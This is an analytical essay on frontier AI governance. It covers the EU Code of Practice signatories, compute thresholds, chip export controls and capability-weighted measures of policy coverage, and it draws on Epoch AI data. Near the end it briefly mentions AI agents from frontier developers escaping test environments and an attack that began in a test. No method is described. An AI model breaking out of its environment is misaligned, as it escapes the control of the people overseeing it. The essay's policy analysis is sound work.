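Developers can show compliance with the AI Act by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is meant only for developers of models with systemic risk.

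The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, had about two dozen names, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the list. Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, four had signed the whole code, one had signed part and four had signed none.

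For catastrophic risk, xAI's partial signature mattered as much as a full one because it covered the safety chapter, which is the relevant part. Many smaller signatories had no model the chapter would cover, yet each added one to the count. Mistral's lack of a published safety framework doesn't necessarily mean it broke its commitment under the code, because developers must give their framework to the EU's AI Office but don't always have to publish it.

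Meta and the Chinese companies still have the same legal duties if they sell a covered model in Europe, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of how many developers the Act binds.

### Where cross-border laws stop

A company can avoid a law based on sales by staying out of the market. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, the licence denied people and companies based in the EU the right to use them. Such a restriction keeps law-abiding businesses away but doesn't protect Europeans from harm, because someone elsewhere can download the model and use it in an attack on Europe. A developer that earns nearly all its money at home may also decide that European customers aren't worth the cost of compliance.

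Some capable models are too small for the legal thresholds. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token, or piece of text, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual estimate is six operations per parameter per token, so training took about

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one. As training becomes more efficient, developers can build equally dangerous models with less computation, so a fixed threshold will miss more of them. The EU can respond by designating smaller models individually.

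Models that stay inside a company are harder to regulate. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used only for research, development or prototyping before release, even though the attack on Hugging Face began in a test. SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally and regularly send a summary to California's Office of Emergency Services. This gives the state some warning but no power to stop a dangerous internal project.

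Weak penalties are another gap. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is always less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, while the European maximum is 3%, at least fifteen times as large a share. But a government can collect a fine only from a company with assets or customers within its reach. It can at most bar a foreign developer with neither from its market, which has no effect if the developer never intended to enter.

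### Countries that supply the chips

A country without a frontier developer can still influence frontier AI if it controls something developers need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the smallest features on advanced chips, and the Dutch government has not allowed it to sell them to China. TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including Nvidia's. Japanese companies supply essential chemicals and machinery, and since July 2023 Japan has required export licences for 23 kinds of chip-making equipment.

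How many of these countries must cooperate depends on the product. Only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet machines, so a Dutch refusal is enough to block a sale, which resembles the best-shot rule. For older lithography machines, a buyer that ASML turns away can go to Nikon in Japan. Both governments then have to refuse, and the weaker restriction determines what the buyer can get. An adoption count leaves all of this out, because an export licence for a machine isn't usually classed as an AI policy.

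Evidence from late 2026 suggests that American controls on finished chips only partly constrain Chinese companies. Washington allows some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China under licence, but Bessent reported a "paucity" of orders, which he attributed to China's efforts to develop its own chips (Mint). A new rule in November implies that Chinese companies had also been using American chips in other countries. It requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States (HeadTopics). American officials are also investigating a suspected case of chip smuggling.

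The controls may also loosen. Trump suggested in November that Nvidia could sell its more advanced Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they are no longer the best available. The leading open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were about three to seven months behind the frontier in 2026, four years after the United States first introduced broad chip controls. The controls haven't kept Chinese developers far from the frontier, though the lag might have been shorter without them.

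Export controls that work can stop a careless developer from building the most capable models, or delay it, which gives others time to prepare. They don't make the developer more careful, and they also provoke the country they target. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the November rule, and disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved when Trump and Xi met three days later (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

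In the race model, the leader's precautions equal its lead divided by the teams' enmity, so this hostility can cancel out the benefit of a longer lead. Suppose chip controls lengthen the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.8. The leader's precautions then fall from 0.6 to 0.5, and the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 50%. If enmity rises only to 0.6, precautions rise to 0.67 and the chance of disaster falls to 33%. So in this model, chip controls make the race safer only if they increase the lead by a larger percentage than they increase enmity.

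## When to weight adoption by share of frontier capability

Two agreements with the same number of members can leave very different amounts of risk. In the earlier example, an agreement joined by 82 of 83 countries left a total risk of 2.0% to 12.1%, depending on which country stayed out. Two other measures depend on who is missing. Capability-weighted adoption is the share of frontier capability held by developers the policy covers. The lag of the strongest uncovered developer is how far, in time, the most capable developer outside the policy trails the frontier.

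Write wᵢ for developer i's share of frontier capability, so that all the shares add up to 1. Let aᵢ be 1 if the policy covers developer i and 0 if it doesn't. Capability-weighted adoption is then

C = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

If all n developers have equal shares, C is the adoption count divided by n.

Suppose five developers, numbered from largest to smallest, have 35%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 5% of the computing power used for frontier AI. Developer 1 is at the frontier. Each of the others is a month behind the one before it, so developer 5 is four months behind the frontier.

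| Developers covered | Adoption count | C | Strongest uncovered developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 80% | 95% | Developer 5, four months behind |
| 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 80% | 65% | Developer 1, at the frontier |
| 1 and 2 | 40% | 65% | Developer 3, two months behind |

A policy that covers four of the five developers scores 95% on C if it leaves out the smallest, but 65% if it leaves out the largest. A policy that covers just the two largest also scores 65%.

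A high C can still be misleading. Suppose the four largest developers, with 95% of the computing power, adopt a policy against publishing dangerous models. C is then 95%, yet developer 5 may reach the same dangerous capability four months later and publish its weights. With the 1% monthly chance of catastrophe used earlier, a four-month delay lowers the chance over two years from 21.4% to 18.2%, a relative reduction of 15%.

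### Which measure suits which risk

For additive risk, C can show how much a policy achieves. When each developer's probability pᵢ of causing a catastrophe is small, the total risk is roughly the sum of these probabilities. Suppose a policy cuts the probability at every developer it covers by the same fraction k. The total risk then falls by the fraction

k × (p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + … + pₙaₙ) / (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

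This is k times C, with each developer weighted by its share of the total risk. The analyst needs weights that follow the risk unless the developers are equally dangerous, in which case the weights are equal and a plain count is enough.

In the earlier example of accidents, nine of ten companies cut their harm tenfold, so k is 0.9, but they have only 40% of the users. The adoption count is 90%, while C, weighted by users, is 40%. The formula gives a 36% fall in harm (0.9 × 40%), which matches the example. Using the adoption count instead of C would have given 81%.

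Weighting adoption by share doesn't measure weakest-link risk, whichever shares are used. Suppose developer 5's share of computing power shrinks from 5% to 1% because the others grow. C rises from 95% to 99%, but if developer 5 is still four months behind, it reaches the dangerous capability on the same day as before. The lag of the strongest uncovered developer measures this risk directly because it estimates how long the others' restraint can keep the capability out of circulation.

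Some policies need more than one measure. If a rule requires chatbots to refuse help with weapons, the risk of casual misuse is better judged by the share of chatbot use the rule covers, and the danger from determined attackers by the most capable developer it doesn't cover.

### How two treaties chose

Treaty drafters face a similar choice when they set the conditions for a treaty to take effect. The Paris Agreement on climate change used both a count and a weighted share. At least 55 parties, together accounting for at least 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, had to join. UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* records that countries met both conditions on 5 October 2016, and the agreement took effect thirty days later.

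The emissions test prevented 55 small countries from bringing the agreement into force without the large emitters, and the country count prevented a few large emitters from doing so alone. A single country could block it only if it produced more than 45% of emissions. Weighting by emissions suits an additive problem, because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, and cuts by some countries help even if others do nothing.

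The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a much stricter rule. All 44 states that its drafters listed as having nuclear power or research reactors must ratify it. The treaty takes effect 180 days after the last of them ratifies, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*. The UN General Assembly adopted it in September 1996, but it was still not in force thirty years later. A document for the treaty's 2025 conference, on the website of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025), notes "no tangible progress" since 2023 towards ratification by the remaining nuclear-weapon states.

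The rule protects members against the case they fear most, in which they give up tests while a rival continues. But it also gives each of the 44 states a veto. Even if each were 95% likely to ratify and decided independently, the chance that all 44 would do so is

0.95⁴⁴ = 10%

The rule doesn't guarantee lasting restraint either. A party can withdraw on six months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests (Peace and Health Blog, 2026). States can also refrain from testing without the treaty. The conference document asks them to maintain their existing moratoria, but stresses that these lack the treaty's permanent and binding force.

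An AI treaty that takes effect only after every listed state joins could have a much shorter list, since few countries have frontier developers. If three states are listed and each is 95% likely to ratify, the chance that all of them join is 86%. Drafters could also set different conditions for different duties to take effect. Rules on accidents could start once members account for most use of AI, because each member's precautions help its own users. A ban on publishing certain dangerous models could take effect only once every state with a developer able to publish one has joined.

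### What to use as a weight

Climate negotiators could weight adoption by emissions, but frontier capability has no agreed unit. The main candidates are the computing power used to train a model, the total computing power a developer uses, scores on benchmark indices, and the number of users.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the best public estimates of total computing power. It covers what five American-owned developers were using for research, training and inference (running finished models) at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The table lists these estimates with each developer's best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index as of 1 September 2026, taken from a separate Epoch AI dataset. It also includes the three highest-scoring Chinese developers. The last column divides each developer's distance from the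 top score by the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year.

| Developer | Chips, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Share of the five | Best index score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 19% | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 28% | 161.7 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot | No estimate | – | 157.3 | 4.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 26% | 157.1 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba | No estimate | – | 156.4 | 5.2 |
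| xAI | 0.62 million | 10% | 156.2 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek | No estimate | – | 155.2 | 6.3 |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 16% | 155.2 | 6.3 |

Developers rank differently by computing power than by score. Anthropic had the highest score but the third-largest supply of chips. Meta had 16% of the five companies' computing power but scored below three Chinese developers that have no weight in Epoch AI's estimates.

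The scores also qualify the earlier case for xAI as the least-constrained frontier developer. DeepSeek trailed xAI by less than a month, so it can't be ruled out for having weaker models. Moonshot, which the Future of Life Institute's safety index doesn't grade, was slightly ahead of both. Mistral, however, was about 17 months behind the frontier. These gaps are approximate because the margins of error for Moonshot, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta all overlap.

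#### Training compute

American and European laws base their thresholds on training compute, but developers rarely publish it. Epoch AI labels its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 "speculative" and gives none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.5 Pro, two of the strongest models of mid-2026.

Even accurate training compute figures could make poor weights, because later developers can achieve similar results with far less computation. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4, released in July 2025, with 5.0 × 10²⁶ operations. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released about six months later, with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴, roughly 1/86 as many, but it scored slightly higher on the index (148.4 against 147.1). Weighting by training compute would have given Moonshot about 1% of xAI's weight.

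#### Total computing power

A developer's total computing power is a better guide to what it can do next, since the company can use the same chips for experiments, training or large numbers of agents. Computing power also has a true zero, so shares of it are meaningful. But the estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% range for Google DeepMind is 1.0 to 2.5 million H100 equivalents. If the other four estimates are right, Google DeepMind's share could be from 18% to 36%.

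Part of that uncertainty comes from deciding which chips to count toward each developer. Google and Meta use many of their chips to recommend content or, in Google's case, to serve outside cloud customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a different ambiguity for Anthropic and OpenAI, because cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft run the two developers' models for their own customers. Whether an analyst counts those chips may change a developer's total by 10% to 25%.

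Weighting adoption by ownership of computing power would give almost no weight to OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the most capable models. They rent almost all of their computing power, whereas Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

The total also includes chips used for inference, which have little to do with new capabilities. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between research and inference. A developer with many customers therefore gets more weight than an equally capable one with few. This helps when measuring accidents but is a drawback when measuring the danger from a new model.

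#### Benchmark indices

A capability index measures what models can do, which seems closer to what we want, but its scores alone don't give shares of capability. Epoch AI set its index's scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It could have chosen other numbers, and it describes absolute scores as meaningless by themselves.

Suppose two developers score 160 and 150. If we divide each score by the total, the stronger developer has 52% of the capability. If we subtract 140 from both scores, they become 20 and 10, and the stronger developer's share rises to 67%, even though the models haven't changed. For the same reason, 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

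Such changes don't affect rankings or gaps. The stronger developer is still first and ten points ahead. Even if every score doubles, the gap d and the yearly rate of progress r both double, so the lag, d/r, stays the same. An index is therefore well suited to identifying the strongest uncovered developer and estimating its lag.

To get shares from an index, we have to link it to a quantity with a true zero. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. If that link still holds, we can give each developer a weight of

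wᵢ = 2^(xᵢ/5) / (2^(x₁/5) + 2^(x₂/5) + … + 2^(xₙ/5))

where xᵢ is its score. Moving the scale's zero now multiplies every term by the same number, which leaves the shares unchanged. By this calculation, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek together had 29% of the capability of the eight developers in the table. If it takes ten points to double the time horizon, their share is 34%.

These figures are rough. The link to time horizons may have changed since the launch, and a model that can work twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its field. A model built for biology or hacking could therefore get much too small a weight. Open-weight models may get too large a weight because of heavier tuning to public tests.

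Labs can also rank differently on different capability indices. Meta was eighth on Epoch AI's scores, dated 1 September. Three days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it third on its Intelligence Index, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. A newer Meta model may explain some of the difference, but the two indices also use different tests.

#### Usage

Usage is the best weight for accidents and casual misuse, but it is hard to measure. OpenAI had around a billion users at the end of 2025, but comparable figures for other developers are harder to find. User counts also give the same weight to a person who uses a model once a month and a company that runs it all day.

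Usage figures also tend to understate the reach of open-weight models because they miss private copies. If a policy leaves out open-weight developers, weighting adoption by usage would therefore overstate how well the policy covers misuse.

#### Countries

Adoption of agreements between governments has to be weighted by country. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg adds up the estimated training compute of the notable models in Epoch AI's database for each year. The United States and China account for nearly all of it. Poleg cautions that the figures cover only one database and don't measure all of a country's investment or capability.

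### How quickly the weights change

Any set of weights needs frequent updates. Epoch AI counts 17 models that took the top place on its index between February 2024 and June 2026 and held it for a median of about seven weeks. Some of them replaced a model from the same company. Based on scores as of September 2026, the leading developer changed nine times, about once every three months, and only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google led.

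Some of those changes were too small to be meaningful, because Epoch AI counts any increase in the estimated score. It also recalculates old scores when it adds new tests and models. In one edition, GPT-5.5 Pro was still 0.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5 after Fable 5's release in June 2026. In the September edition, Fable 5 was 0.8 points ahead, although neither model had changed.

Computing power can also move quickly between developers. Epoch AI's newsletter *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has roughly 300,000 H100 equivalents. If nothing else had changed since December, the contract would have raised Anthropic's share of the five companies' computing power from 19% to 24% and halved xAI's from 10% to 5%. A policy that covered only Anthropic would have gained five points on C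 without any other developer adopting it.

C can rise for years without any change in policy. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025. If that share grows by a third each year, it will double in about two and a half years. An agreement between the two companies would then appear to have doubled its coverage, although other developers would be no more constrained than before.

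The strongest uncovered developer also trails the frontier by a varying amount, but within a range that defenders can plan for. Epoch AI found that since 2023, Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. If a policy covers only American developers, defenders would be unwise to count on much more than four months of lead time.

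### Four agreements by three measures

The table compares the Seoul commitments, the EU's Code of Practice, the White House accord and the Paris declaration of February 2025 on all three measures. It gives two versions of C. One uses the computing power of the five American-owned developers, and the other uses the weights we derived for all eight developers from index scores and time horizons. We count a developer as covered by the Paris declaration if its home government signed.

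| Agreement | Adoption count | C by computing power, five developers | C by index and time horizon, eight developers | Strongest uncovered developer, 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | 20 companies | 100% | 71% | Moonshot, 4.4 months behind |
| EU code, safety chapter | About 26 companies | 84% | 63% | Moonshot, 4.4 months behind |
| White House accord | 6 companies | 100% | 71% | Moonshot, 4.4 months behind |
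| Paris declaration | About 60 countries | 0% | 29% | Anthropic, at the frontier |

The Paris declaration had by far the most signatories and the lowest coverage. All five developers in the first version of C belong to American companies, and the United States didn't sign. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but the United Kingdom didn't sign either. China did sign, which raises C to 29% in the version that gives weight to Chinese developers.

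The Seoul commitments have more than three times as many signatories as the White House accord, but the two agreements score the same on every other measure. The additional Seoul signatories include Samsung and IBM, which don't compete at the frontier. Limiting the Seoul count to the twelve companies that have published a safety framework wouldn't change C, because all five American-owned developers are among the twelve.

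Nvidia's signature on the White House accord raised the count from five to six but added little. Its best model in Epoch AI's data, Nemotron 3 Ultra, was more than 16 months behind the frontier, so the company has almost no weight as a developer. Its importance comes from the chips it sells to the others.

Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU code. Measured by the five developers' computing power, C is 84% for the safety chapter but only 74% for the whole code, because xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta accounts for the 16% that the safety chapter doesn't cover. It is uncertain how many of Meta's chips serve frontier AI, so the safety chapter's coverage could be anywhere from 76% to 89%.

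Meta is the best-known developer outside the code, but Epoch AI's index put Moonshot, which is also outside it, about two months ahead. On Artificial Analysis's ranking, Meta would be the strongest developer outside the code, and its lag would be shorter than Epoch AI's scores suggest. European officials deciding which company to persuade next would reach different conclusions depending on which index they used.

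The 100% figures for the Seoul commitments and the White House accord partly reflect which developers Epoch AI included. If Moonshot had 300,000 H100 equivalents (an invented figure), adding it to the five would lower C for both agreements only from 100% to 95%. As in the example of developer 5, each agreement would cover 95% of the computing power while a capable developer about four months behind remained outside it.

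A broader total changes C far more. The world had roughly 16 million H100 equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, on Epoch AI's preferred assumptions, and the five companies used about 6.1 million of them, or 38% of all AI computing power. Much of the rest runs recommendation systems, image generators and other software unrelated to frontier models, so 38% understates coverage of the frontier. But it shows how much hardware exists outside the five companies.

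### What the weights leave out

That spare hardware matters because C describes only current developers. A new company could rent chips and approach the frontier before anyone gave it a weight. Thinking Machines first appeared in Epoch AI's data in July 2026, with a model about ten and a half months behind the frontier. A law with a threshold covers such a company as soon as it trains a large enough model, while a pledge doesn't cover it until it signs. C can therefore understate the advantage of a law over a pledge when both cover the same developers today.

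C also gives no weight to countries that supply the industry, such as the Netherlands, or to cloud companies that rent chips to others. Their importance depends on whether they could stop the strongest uncovered developer from training its next model. Adding them to C with a small weight would hide the fact that some of them could do this alone.

Another problem is that aᵢ is either 1 or 0, whether a policy is strict or almost empty. We can replace it with eᵢ, the fraction by which the policy cuts developer i's risk:

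E = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ

Suppose the EU code cut the risk by half at every developer it covers, and the White House accord cut it by a tenth. Weighted by computing power, E would be 42% for the code and 10% for the accord, even though the accord has the higher C. These effects are hypothetical, but the two agreements do differ in legal backing. The European Commission has confirmed the code as an adequate voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act, according to its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Euronews contrasts the accord with the EU's approach in the title of its 2026 article, *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves*.

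The accord's effect may still grow. On 3 December, the White House and the six signatories set dates for putting parts of it into practice, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The adoption count will stay at six companies and C at 100%, however much these steps improve the companies' precautions.

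The Paris Call for AI Safety, which President Macron of France launched in November 2026, has a similar weakness. It is separate from the Paris declaration of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the seven companies that signed it, so it covers at least 48% of the five developers' computing power. The developers promised to disclose known risks and to build shutdown mechanisms into their models. But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement specified no timetable or sanctions. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the call lacks effective enforcement.

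The strongest uncovered developer can also be a misleading measure, because a developer outside an agreement isn't necessarily careless. Meta is outside the EU code but has its own safety framework, and Moonshot, which signed none of the three company agreements in the table, scaled back the offensive cyber functions of Kimi K3.1 Pro. A slightly weaker developer with no precautions could be more dangerous than either. An analyst who knows enough about companies' practices should look for the strongest developer without adequate precautions, whether or not it has signed an agreement.

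The most serious objection is that a developer's share of capability may differ greatly from its share of risk. Suppose developer 5, with 5% of the computing power, accounts for half the total risk because it takes no precautions. A policy that covers the other four has a C of 95%, but it can't remove more than half the risk. C can also understate how much risk a policy could remove. If only developer 1's agents are capable enough to break out of a test environment, developer 1 might account for 90% of the risk of such an accident. A policy that covers it alone would have a C of 35% and could remove up to 90% of that risk.

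Both situations are plausible. The companies with the worst safety grades in 2026 were not at the frontier, but the best-documented escapes involved agents from two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Since nobody can measure shares of risk, an analyst can calculate C with several sets of weights, including one that assigns most of the risk to developers outside the policy. If C is high even with those weights, the policy's coverage is good for additive risk. For a capability that becomes dangerous as soon as one developer publishes it, how far the strongest developer without adequate precautions lags behind the frontier is more informative than any of these shares.
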